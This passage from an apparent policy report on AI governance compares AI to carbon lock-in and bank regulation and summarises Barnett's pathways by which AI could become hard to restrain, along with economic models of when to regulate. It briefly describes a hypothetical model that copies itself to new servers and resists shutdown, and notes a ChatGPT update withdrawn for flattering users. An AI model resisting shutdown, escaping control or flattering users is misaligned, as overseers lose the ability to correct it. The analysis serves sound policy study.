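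A shared compute threshold acts partly like a risk weight. It gives developers everywhere a reason to stay just below the same number, where no regulator has a duty to look closely at their models. If one country lowered its threshold, some of those models would come under scrutiny, much as the American leverage ratio covered assets to which Basel gave a low weight. A treaty that set a maximum level of strictness, or required identical thresholds, would prevent countries from doing this.

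The German study suggests that using different tests would not be enough if companies ran them all themselves. Developers want low risk scores for the same reason that banks wanted low default estimates, so even quite different tests could err in the same direction. Supervisors can check a bank's estimates against thousands of actual defaults, but AI regulators have no comparable record of catastrophic failures, so they could be slower to notice that the reported risks were too low.

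The selling spiral that Persaud described has no close equivalent in AI safety testing. One bank's sales directly reduce the value of what other banks hold, but one developer's failed test does not usually make another developer's model more dangerous. The main arguments for diversity in AI are therefore that it reduces the risk of shared blind spots and lets regulators learn by comparing different rules.

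## Carbon lock-in and the cost of delayed climate action

The treaties and banking standards described so far are mainly cases of rule lock-in. The best-documented case of technology entrenchment is energy from coal, oil and gas, which governments have tried to cut back for more than thirty years. Researchers have explained how it became so hard to replace, and they can measure part of this entrenchment in tonnes of carbon dioxide.

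### How early buyers decide the winner

The explanation starts with increasing returns: a technology becomes more worthwhile to each new user as more people adopt it, because makers learn from experience, prices fall and repair shops open. The economist Brian Arthur built a simple model of this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Economists were slow to accept it. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper, it took six years and 14 rewrites to publish.

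In Arthur's model, technologies A and B compete to replace an old one. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each buys whichever is worth more to them at that moment and then keeps it. Suppose a buyer's favourite is worth 10 and the other technology 5, and each earlier sale of a technology adds 2 to its value for later buyers:

| Buyer | Natural favourite | Value of A | Value of B | Buys | Total sales (A–B) |
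|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 5 | A | 1–0 |
| 2 | B | 7 | 10 | B | 1–1 |
| 3 | A | 12 | 7 | A | 2–1 |
| 4 | A | 14 | 7 | A | 3–1 |
| 5 | B | 11 | 12 | B | 3–2 |
| 6 | A | 16 | 9 | A | 4–2 |
| 7 | A | 18 | 9 | A | 5–2 |
| 8 | B | 15 | 14 | A | 6–2 |

The eighth buyer would naturally choose B, but A's lead of three sales is now worth 6, which outweighs a preference of 5. From then on everybody buys A. If the same line of buyers had had the opposite preferences, B would have won. In general, buyers abandon their favourite once the other technology's lead exceeds:

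preference for the favourite ÷ value added by each earlier sale

Here that is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, so a lead of three is decisive, and random arrivals produce one after nine sales on average. If the preference were ten times as strong, the decisive lead would be 26 and would take 676 sales on average, because the average number of sales needed is the square of the lead.

After the eighth sale, a subsidy of slightly more than 3 would persuade the next buyer who prefers B to choose it. After another hundred sales of A, the subsidy would have to exceed 203. This is a small example of Collingridge's power problem, and it arises even though every buyer chose sensibly.

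The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose everyone values A at 10 and B at 5 at first, and each sale of A raises its value by 1, while each sale of B would raise its value by 3. Every buyer chooses A, because B stays at 5 if nobody buys it. After ten sales A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 35 after the same number.

Arthur thought something like this might have happened with cars. Petrol gained a decisive lead over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better, and later engineering studies suggested that a well-developed steam car might have been preferable. Such claims are hard to prove, because nobody developed the losing technology as far. In 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged another of Arthur's examples, the QWERTY keyboard, arguing that the evidence for a faster layout was poor.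 But Collingridge's problem can arise even when the winning technology was the best choice at the time.

### Carbon lock-in

Arthur's model contains only buyers. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) added companies, professions, governments and habits. He argued that industrial economies are locked into fossil fuels because these developed together and now support one another, an arrangement he called a techno-institutional complex.

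In his account of the car, a government builds roads, more people drive because they can reach more places, and their fuel taxes fund more roads. Meanwhile the industry consolidates around one design. In the 1890s about 1,900 American firms made more than 3,200 versions of petrol vehicles. By 1955 General Motors, Ford and Chrysler held 90% of the domestic market. American companies funded nearly 90% of their investment between 1952 and 1995 from their own earnings, and established firms tend to put that money into improving what they already make. Universities train highway engineers, and makers of cement, rubber and paving bricks lobby for roads.

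People also arrange their homes, work and leisure around driving, and then defend driving. In 1995 the United States abandoned the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour it had introduced during the oil crises to save fuel. Unruh also cites an estimate that governments still gave fossil fuels $200 billion a year in subsidies in the late 1990s, when they already knew about climate change.

Unruh explained carbon lock-in through a narrative and acknowledged that nobody yet had a good formal model of how technologies and institutions evolve together. He showed persuasively why change is slow but didn't estimate how slow. He thought lock-in was persistent but expected new technologies to break it eventually.

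*Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, and that emissions from the power sector fell by 0.9%. Increasing returns helped, since solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them. Early subsidies in countries such as Germany paid for much of this manufacturing experience. If every government had waited for cheap panels before buying any, the panels would probably have stayed expensive for longer.

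### Counting committed emissions

Committed emissions are what existing power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings will emit if people run them as usual until they wear out. A coal plant that emits 4 million tonnes a year and lasts 40 years has 29 years left if it is 11 years old, about the average age in China at the end of 2018. Its committed emissions are then 116 million tonnes. If it is 33, about the average in the EU, they are 28 million.

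Researchers compare global committed emissions with the remaining carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure* (Davis and colleagues, 2010) estimated committed emissions at 496 billion tonnes, enough to bring mean warming to about 1.3°C. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated 658 billion tonnes as of the end of 2018. A study of European power plants still used the 2019 paper's figure in October 2026.

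The remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C has since shrunk to 150 billion tonnes of CO2, less than four years of emissions at the current rate, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The project's 2025 estimate was 170 billion tonnes, and people then emitted about 43 billion, so scientists must also have revised the estimate upwards.

| Year of count | Committed emissions (billion tonnes) | Budget left for 1.5°C (billion tonnes) |
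|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 496 (range 282–701) | Roughly 850 |
| 2018 | 658 (range 226–1,479) | 420–580 |
| 2026 | Roughly 350 or more | 150 |

Two of these entries are rough calculations. The 2010 budget is today's figure plus about 41 billion tonnes for each year since. The 2026 commitment is Tong and colleagues' 658 billion tonnes minus eight years of global fossil emissions, at about 38 billion a year. This subtracts too much, because some of those emissions came from newer equipment, and it leaves out what that equipment will emit in future. But it assumes that owners keep running the older equipment as before.

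In 2010, people could probably have used everything they had already built until it wore out and still stayed within 1.5°C, provided they built nothing more that burned fossil fuels. By 2018, they would also have had to close plants early, capture their emissions or remove carbon dioxide from the air. A limit of 2°C left more room, but existing equipment and the power plants then planned would together have emitted 846 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, out of a budget of 1,170 to 1,500 billion.

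The range around Tong and colleagues' estimate is wide mostly because owners might run their plants and factories for more or less time, and at higher or lower output. The low figure assumes that they last 20 years and run at 20% of capacity, and the high figure assumes 60 years and 80%. Committed emissions are therefore a default that governments can change, at a price. Power and industry account for more than three-quarters of committed emissions but less than a quarter of the value of the equipment, about $5 trillion out of $22 trillion. Closing those plants early would therefore avoid the most emissions for each dollar lost.

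*Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance*, which examines a proposed coal mine in Cumbria, cites an estimate that burning the fossil fuel reserves already under development would release 936 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2020, the remaining carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C was 500 billion tonnes.

### What a decade of delay costs

Delay raises costs partly because it leaves less time. If emissions are now E a year and fall by the same share r every year, they will eventually add up to E(1 − r)/r. To stay within a budget B, the yearly cut has to be:

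r = E / (E + B)

If emissions are 40 billion tonnes a year and the remaining budget is 800 billion, emissions must fall by 40/840, or 4.8%, a year to stay within it. Ten years at the same level would use up half the budget and raise the required cut to 40/440, or 9.1%, a year. Limiting warming to 1.5°C now requires a cut of 22% a year, because emissions are 43.3 billion tonnes a year and 150 billion tonnes of the budget are left. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because the war with Iran disrupted oil supplies.

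Steeper cuts mean scrapping equipment that still works and building replacements in a hurry. In 2014 the US president's Council of Economic Advisers pooled 16 modelling studies and estimated that each decade of delay raises the cost of meeting a given climate target by about 40% on average, so two decades would nearly double it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's assessment the same year looked at what would happen to the cost of meeting targets of roughly 2°C if global greenhouse gas emissions were still above 55 billion tonnes in 2030. Costs between 2030 and 2050 would typically be 44% higher than with immediate action, though most results ranged from 2% to 78%.

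These estimates compare two routes to the same target. They leave out cases in which a model could not reach the target after the delay, so they understate the cost of delay. But most of the models also assume the future is known, so they leave out the value of what a government might learn by waiting. That omission matters little for a target people have already settled on, but a great deal when nobody knows what the target should be.

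Uncertainty about future carbon prices gives owners of existing fossil fuel plants a reason to delay closing them. Rhoden (2026), in *Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants*, modelled 850 plants whose owners decide every five years whether to close them. Owners cannot reopen a closed plant if the carbon price later falls. In the model, the price at which closing becomes worthwhile is therefore about a tenth higher when future prices are uncertain than when they are steady with the same average.

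Rhoden's model uses illustrative prices and leaves out some payments that keep real plants open, so it is not a forecast. But its result is consistent with Boockmann and Thurner's point about treaties, since a rule that governments can easily relax gives plant owners a reason to delay closing.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Climate change is a strong example of the power problem but a weak one of the information problem. People understood the mechanism of warming decades before they understood its harm. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet. In a book published in English in 1908, the year of Collingridge's motor car example, he predicted that burning coal would cause this warming, but he expected it to make the climate more pleasant.

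By 1995, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. Unruh turned to lock-in because scientific doubt no longer explained why governments did so little. Annual fossil emissions are now about two-thirds higher than in 1990. Kevin Frazier has proposed an international AI research body modeled on the panel. But governments acted slowly even after the panel told them what they needed to know, so its history is a warning about relying on research alone.

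The delay after 1990 is much weaker evidence about whether governments should regulate before they understand a danger. By then they knew which gas to limit and could measure it in tonnes, whatever technology produced it. Nobody has an equivalent unit for the danger from AI, or a budget to compare it with, so the figure of 40% a decade does not apply to AI.

A narrow rule can go wrong even when it uses a good unit of measurement. From 2001 Britain taxed new cars according to their carbon dioxide emissions. Diesel cars emit less carbon dioxide per mile than petrol cars, and their share of new sales rose from about one in seven in 2000 to half by 2012. But they emit more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and many were still on the road long after ministers had turned against them.

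The most obvious objection to the comparison is that power plants last for decades, whereas companies replace AI chips and models within a few years. Lifespan has a large effect on committed emissions. Industry and road transport each emitted roughly 6 billion tonnes in 2018, but Tong and colleagues attributed 162 billion tonnes of committed emissions to industry and only 64 billion to all transport, mainly because vehicles wear out much sooner.

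Yet the car is Collingridge's own example of entrenchment. If a car lasts 15 years, drivers have replaced the whole fleet about eight times since 1908, and most cars still burn petrol or diesel. Each time, the existing roads, filling stations, carmakers and commuting habits made another petrol car the sensible purchase. AI could likewise become deeply entrenched even though its chips are short-lived, if the businesses that depend on it and the companies that lobby for it last much longer than the hardware.

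## What could make advanced AI harder to govern later

Governments that decide in a few years that AI has become too dangerous may no longer be able to restrain it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 developments that could take that option away and rates each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse.

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of more advanced AI, and he helped write its draft treaty. In an analysis published in August, he assesses whether each development would obstruct an agreement like that draft, which would limit training compute, gather chips in monitored data centres and restrict research. He argues that governments that only wanted to slow or steer AI would need much the same monitoring, though he concedes that it matters less for rules based on lawsuits or company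 reports. The ratings are his own judgement, and he gives no probabilities or dates.

### Losing track of chips and outgrowing thresholds

An agreement of this kind depends on knowing where the chips are. That is still feasible because relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and smuggled chips leave no records. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged a company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Legal sales also spread chips. In May the United States cleared ten Chinese firms to buy Nvidia's H200.

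Barnett thinks it would be difficult to recover from losing track of either existing chips or new production. Governments could make this worse by stockpiling chips before a ban or keeping inspectors out of military sites. He thinks a failure of monitoring equipment would be reversible, because states that stopped trusting the equipment could still switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm they were off. Those states would then lose the benefits of running AI.

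Better algorithms make compute thresholds less effective. Barnett rates both continued algorithmic progress and the arrival of a new, much cheaper way of building AI as almost impossible to reverse. Nobody can make researchers forget a method once it has spread. He rates two other threats to thresholds as difficult to reverse: advances in distributed training, which splits one training run across many sites, and the failure of restrictions on research. Few people can currently advance the field, so governments might manage to supervise them, but governments would have much less success once AI systems did the research.

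### Why nobody can recall a released model

Barnett rates building a dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing one that can run without human help as almost impossible to reverse. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help build another model that could, or do either after someone modified it.

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Once a developer publishes them, thousands of people can download the file, and every copy works without the developer's servers. The developer has no list of these copies and no way to switch them off. A company that runs a model only on its own servers keeps much more control. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users too much.

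A leak can have the same effect as publication. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and copies were circulating publicly within two weeks. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, uses this case to argue that testing a model before release comes too late, since a dangerous model can get out as soon as it exists.

Governments may also struggle to verify that an unreleased model has been deleted. Developers normally train a model on many chips at once and save versions along the way, which leaves many copies. A government could order a company to destroy them all, but it could not prove to a rival government that none had survived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

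If a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it, which is much harder than controlling who trains it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. If eight are enough, the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips could form 2.5 million clusters large enough to run the model, but at most about 2,000 clusters of the 10,000 chips needed to train it. Inspectors looking for forbidden training can concentrate on very large buildings. To stop people from running a particular model, they would also need to find small clusters and know what each was doing. The institute's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Barnett thinks a dangerous model could very likely run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring.

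A model that could copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet, and he doubts that even those would be certain to work.

### How entrenched AI was in 2026

The remaining pathways are political. Society may come to depend on AI, power may spread beyond the United States and China, or those two countries may go to war. Barnett rates all of these as difficult to reverse. He considers three others reversible: AI companies gaining influence, states refusing inspections, and nobody being willing to punish violations. Some of these changes can already be measured.

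Investment is the clearest sign of entrenchment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, nearly three times what they spent in 2024. Much of that goes on chips that will be out of date in a few years, but other commitments last longer. These four companies and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, including some 30-year leases, though not all of it is for data centres, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company with decades of rent to pay has a strong reason to oppose limits on what it can sell.

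OpenAI said in early December that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, and that over 100 million people paid for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

Businesses seem to depend on AI less than these figures suggest. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Such a firm could manage without newer models, and probably without AI altogether. However, the survey dates from early 2026 at the latest, and use is rising. The share of American businesses using AI grew from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October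 2026, according to US Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Census figures are lower than 69% partly because the two surveys covered different firms and asked different questions.

AI companies and their executives also spent heavily on the American elections of November 2026, with poor results. The money went through super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, and that most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. On election day, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

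The $79 million came from two opposing networks, so it overstates the industry's united strength. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation, while Public First, backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two spent $21.3 million supporting and opposing a co-author of New York's AI safety law in a single primary in the state. He lost to an opponent who also campaigned on AI safety.

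Spending has grown much faster than dependence on AI, and the industry could not buy the political support it wanted. This fits Barnett's view that company influence is reversible. The votes on data centres are weaker evidence of support for restraining AI, since people can object to a large building nearby for many other reasons. Lobbying may also work better than election spending. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites a rise of more than 50% in the digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels over four years, to $175 million in 2025. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems the following year.

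### Reasons to think later rules could still work

Waiting might make an agreement easier to enforce. Engineers have early designs for chips that report their own location and for equipment that can distinguish training from other uses. If manufacturers built these features into every new chip, the older, untracked chips would gradually wear out or become outdated. That would help less if better algorithms kept making old chips more useful. The tools also have to withstand a hostile government, and Barnett says they are still only prototypes and demonstrations.

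Governments may also become more willing to regulate AI later. Chatham House thinks a lasting system for governing AI may emerge "only in response to a crisis situation". In its view, the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty, and China cannot accept inspectors who want access to confidential model weights. A frightening accident could change both positions. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other too, but they agreed to intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites under the START treaties.

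But that only forecasts when governments will act, and late action could still fail. A crisis might persuade leaders to count AI chips, but they still wouldn't know where the chips had gone. Late action would also do little if the crisis came from a model whose weights were already public. Governments have set aside little money to prepare. The EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, less than the four largest American investors spend on capital projects in a day.

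If researchers learned which abilities were dangerous and what produced them, governments might be able to restrict those and leave other AI alone. But nobody can yet tell when it would be too late for restraint to work. Barnett admits that no one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and concludes that governments should act before the evidence is clear.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) make a similar argument from epidemics in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. Closing a border early, on poor information, can stop a disease that has barely arrived, while closing it later, on excellent information, may achieve nothing. The case for a drastic measure can therefore weaken as knowledge improves. But a treaty is much harder to undo than a border closure, which a government can reverse within days. Kolt and colleagues also want early rules to change as new information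 comes in.

The history of car safety offers some support for waiting. The United States had more than 90 million motor vehicles when Congress passed its first major vehicle safety law in 1966, and road deaths per mile have since fallen by more than three-quarters. The death rate was already falling before 1966, so the law explains only part of the decline.

Medicines are a better example. American law did not require companies to prove that a drug worked until 1962, after thalidomide had injured more than 10,000 babies around the world. Regulators then reviewed more than 3,000 products already approved and found about 1,000 ineffective. They could correct mistakes more than 20 years old because they knew who made each drug and could order it off the market.

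Aviation fits less well, because governments agreed on their first air navigation convention in 1919, when hardly anyone had flown. But most of the improvement in safety came much later. The risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

In all three industries, regulators could still act after the first accidents by grounding an aircraft, withdrawing a drug or waiting for old cars to be scrapped. AI that companies run on their own servers is at least as easy to correct. The precedents do not cover models whose weights have been published, or the irreparable accidents that Miotti fears.

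### Which early steps need a treaty

Barnett recommends several measures, all well short of a halt, that he thinks would cost relatively little now. Countries could track AI chips, make developers report dangerous abilities and incidents, protect whistleblowers and fund research on monitoring. The United States and China could tell each other where their main data centres are. A country can do most of this alone and repeal it if it proves unnecessary.

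| Pathway | Barnett's rating | What early action would take |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips become untraceable | Difficult | Cheap steps: chip registers, location checks, action against smuggling |
| New chip production becomes untraceable | Difficult | Cheap steps: export controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Someone defeats the monitoring | Reversible | Cheap steps: research on stronger tools |
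| Distributed training improves | Difficult | A treaty to limit the research, though chip registers help |
| Algorithms keep improving | Almost impossible | A treaty to limit the research |
| A much cheaper way of building AI appears | Almost impossible | A treaty to limit the research |
| Restrictions on research fail | Difficult | A treaty with inspections |
| Someone builds a dangerous model | Almost impossible | A treaty; reporting duties give warning only |
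| Someone releases a dangerous model | Almost impossible | National rules on security and release, then a treaty to cover other countries |
| Someone releases a dangerous autonomous model | Almost impossible | The same |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult | National policy, such as keeping essential services able to run without it |
| AI companies gain influence | Reversible | National law on lobbying and elections |
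| States refuse inspections | Reversible | Cheap steps: talks and exchanges of information |
| Nobody punishes violations | Reversible | A treaty with credible penalties |
| Power spreads, or the US and China go to war | Difficult | Diplomacy now; a treaty is easier while two countries lead |

The easier steps mostly protect against losing track of hardware and against distrust between states. They do much less about the five developments that Barnett thinks are almost impossible to reverse. National laws in the United States and China could slow those developments for a while, since most leading developers work there, but each country would worry about falling behind the other. Someone who expects a dangerous model within a year or two therefore has reason to want a treaty now, despite the risk of locking in its rules. For someone who expects such a model much later, the easier steps allow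 time to write a better treaty.

Measures that make AI chips easier to find have side effects. Barnett suggests limiting how many chips small buyers can purchase directly, so that they rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. The chips would be easier to find, but the cloud companies would gain customers and bargaining power, and Barnett also worries about company influence. A country could reduce that risk by registering the chips small buyers own and letting the buyers keep them.

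## Option value, irreversibility and when to act

A country that registers small buyers' AI chips can scrap the register if it proves useless, but nobody can take back a model once its weights are public. Economists have a theory about choosing between reversible and irreversible steps. They first applied it to wild land and roads, and since 2023 several have built models of AI regulation that depend on the same distinction.

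### The value of keeping a choice open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the theory in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a case in which somebody wants to develop land but nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state.

Suppose a government can dam a valley now or in ten years. The dam is worth 6 in each decade, and the wild valley is worth 5 in the first. In the second decade, the wild valley will be worth 10 if a plant that grows there yields a medicine and nothing if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

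| Choice | Expected value over two decades |
|---|---|
| Build the dam now | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Wait, then decide without learning about the plant | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Wait, then decide after learning about the plant | 5 + (½ × 10 + ½ × 6) = 13 |

A planner who uses the wild valley's average value, which is 5 in both decades, builds the dam at once. But if researchers will have studied the plant by the second decade, waiting is better. The new knowledge adds 2, the difference between 13 and 11, to the value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher called this gain quasi-option value, a form of option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Quasi-option value does not depend on a dislike of risk, since the calculation uses plain averages.

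The same year, Henry reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), using the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often.

Waiting has this value only if people can learn something in the meantime, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out. In the valley example, waiting without learning is worth 11, less than building the dam. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, adds that reversibility is a matter of degree and that people who delay can miss the chance to act effectively.

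The theory can also favour putting off a costly rule. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares the 1974 papers with later work by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck on business investment. A company that can't get its money back from a factory has a reason to wait until it knows more about demand. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) lists both global warming and sunk investments as irreversible changes. A government deciding on climate policy therefore has one reason to cut emissions early and another to put off spending money it can't recover. Governments considering an AI treaty are in a similar position if the technology may become hard to control and the treaty may be hard to revise.

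### When the rule and the technology are both hard to change

The model and numbers in this illustration are invented. In the first of two periods, governments either adopt a rule or wait. Before the second period, everyone learns whether the technology is dangerous.

- p is the chance that the technology is dangerous, here 0.1.
- c is the cost per period of a rule that turns out to be unneeded, here 1.
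- H is the harm per period from a danger that nobody controls, here 10.
- r is the chance that governments can revise a wrong rule after the first period.
- q is the chance that they can still control a dangerous technology after the first period.

If governments act and the technology is safe, they pay c in the first period, and they pay it again in the second unless they manage to revise the rule. If they wait and the technology is dangerous, they suffer H in the first period and again in the second unless they can still bring it under control:

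expected cost of acting now = (1 − p) × c × (2 − r)

expected cost of waiting = p × H × (2 − q)

| Situation | Acting now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule hard to revise, technology still controllable (r = 0.2, q = 0.9) | 1.62 | 1.10 | Waiting |
| Rule easy to revise, technology hard to control (r = 0.9, q = 0.2) | 0.99 | 1.80 | Acting now |

The danger, the harm and the cost of the rule are the same in both rows, so two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about when to regulate it. The record of treaty amendments is evidence about r, and Barnett's ratings are a judgement about q. Both r and q vary within AI. A limit in a treaty text that needs unanimous consent to amend has a much lower r than one in an adjustable annex, and a published model has a much lower q than one that a company runs on its own servers.

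In this example, r and q can at most double either cost, so acting now is better whenever pH is more than twice (1 − p)c, regardless of r and q. The values of r and q matter more when mistakes can last longer. If an uncorrected mistake lasts for nine further periods instead of one, acting costs 7.38 and waiting costs 1.90 in the first row, while acting costs 1.71 and waiting costs 8.20 in the second.

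The sums so far assume that the early rule works. Suppose instead that it prevents only a share e of the harm, because its authors chose a poor threshold or test. Governments can improve the rule after the first period only if they can revise it, so acting now costs more by:

p × (1 − e) × H × (2 − r)

If the rule stops half the harm, the loss from acting rises from 1.62 to 2.52 in the first row and from 0.99 to 1.54 in the second. Acting is still better in the second row, but waiting is now far better in the first.

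The same formulas show how likely danger has to be before acting pays:

| Situation | Rule stops all the harm | Rule stops half the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rule hard to revise, technology still controllable | p above 14% | p above 47% |
| Rule easy to revise, technology hard to control | p above 6% | p above 8% |

If governments can easily improve a weak rule, its weakness barely alters the case for acting early. If they can't, and could probably have controlled the technology later anyway, the rule is justified only when the chance of danger is at least close to even. The argument that an AI treaty is premature is strongest in this second case.

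### Learning by waiting

In the illustration, the truth becomes known after one period regardless of what anyone does. Economists who model AI regulation disagree about that assumption more than any other.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) imagine a planner, a government that wants the best result for society, deciding when each sector of the economy should adopt AI. AI makes output grow faster but may lead to a disaster, such as widespread disinformation or cyberattacks. If the disaster comes, some sectors that already use AI can't go back. The paper assumes that the planner learns about this risk only as time passes, so each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming, however many sectors have adopted AI.

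In one numerical example, there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years it falls to about 3%. If a disaster happens, each sector using AI has a 50% chance of being unable to stop using it. If AI raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, the best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and take about 40 years to reach full adoption.

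If AI raises growth to 3.8%, the best policy in the model takes almost 60 years, because more capable AI does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay sacrifices little by comparison.

Companies adopt AI faster than the planner would because they don't bear all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a different tax for each sector. Where a government knows too little to set those taxes, they suggest keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date. They admit the numbers behind the 40 years are extremely uncertain. Actual adoption has not followed this path, since most firms in one large survey were using AI about three years after ChatGPT came out.

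"Waiting" here means delaying the technology, whereas Leicht and other critics of early rules want to delay regulation. If companies keep building and selling AI while governments study it, society learns but doesn't keep its options open. Acemoglu and Lensman's result therefore supports early restrictions on use, provided governments can relax them as confidence grows.

### Learning by doing

Some harms may appear only when people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that the more widely people adopt AI in a first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm it does.

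Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI turns out to be harmful, damage of 4. Call the chance that it is harmful μ. If adoption is reversible, and benefits count equally whenever they come, then:

value of full adoption = (1 − 4μ) + (1 − μ)

The first bracket is the expected payoff in the first period. By the second period the planner knows whether AI is safe and keeps it only if it is, for a payoff of 1. A planner who learns from use should adopt AI if μ is below 40%, compared with 25% for one who could never learn. When μ is between 25% and 40%, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe.

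The best level of adoption changes if nobody can reverse it. With the same numbers and a 20% chance of harm, a planner who would otherwise adopt AI fully adopts it at only two-thirds of full scale, so that less of the economy is stuck with it if harm appears. At a 28% chance, a planner who would otherwise avoid AI altogether adopts it at 43% of full scale, because good news would justify going further.

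Gans argues that laboratory studies can't show how people will adapt to a technology. In schools, for example, AI might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but it might also give them personal teaching that helps more in the long run. His argument is convincing for the harms he mainly has in mind, such as job losses and misinformation, but much weaker for irreversible harms.

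A limited trial can provide some of the same knowledge as a full release, with less exposure to harm. In the November 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found that neither official approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself in their model. Combining testing with legal liability for harm came close to the best possible result if testing was cheap.

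By May 2026, Guerreiro and colleagues had revised their answer and were proposing approval in two stages. A regulator first either allows a release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to permit wider release or withdraw the system. Larger trials are more likely to reveal something, but each increase in size adds less to that chance. In one case that fits their formula, a trial a quarter of the size needed to guarantee an answer has a 50% chance of producing one.

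Taxes do not work well in this model because developers are more optimistic than the public about the harm. The regulator can't observe developers' beliefs, so it can't predict how they will respond to a given tax. Two-stage approval avoids this problem because the regulator bases its decision on its own view of the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues compare two-stage approval to Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

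Their model assumes the regulator can withdraw a system after a bad trial, so it fits AI that companies run themselves much better than AI whose weights have been published. Their recommendation also changed within two and a half years, which is a reason not to fix any one of these schemes in a treaty.

### An adaptive speed limit

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from the passage of time and from use of the technology. In their model, a company can scale a technology up but never back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society, because it keeps more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly how willing it is to take risks.

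One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale a technology by each date. A regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, then adjusts the cap as information arrives. The company may stop anywhere below the cap without penalty.

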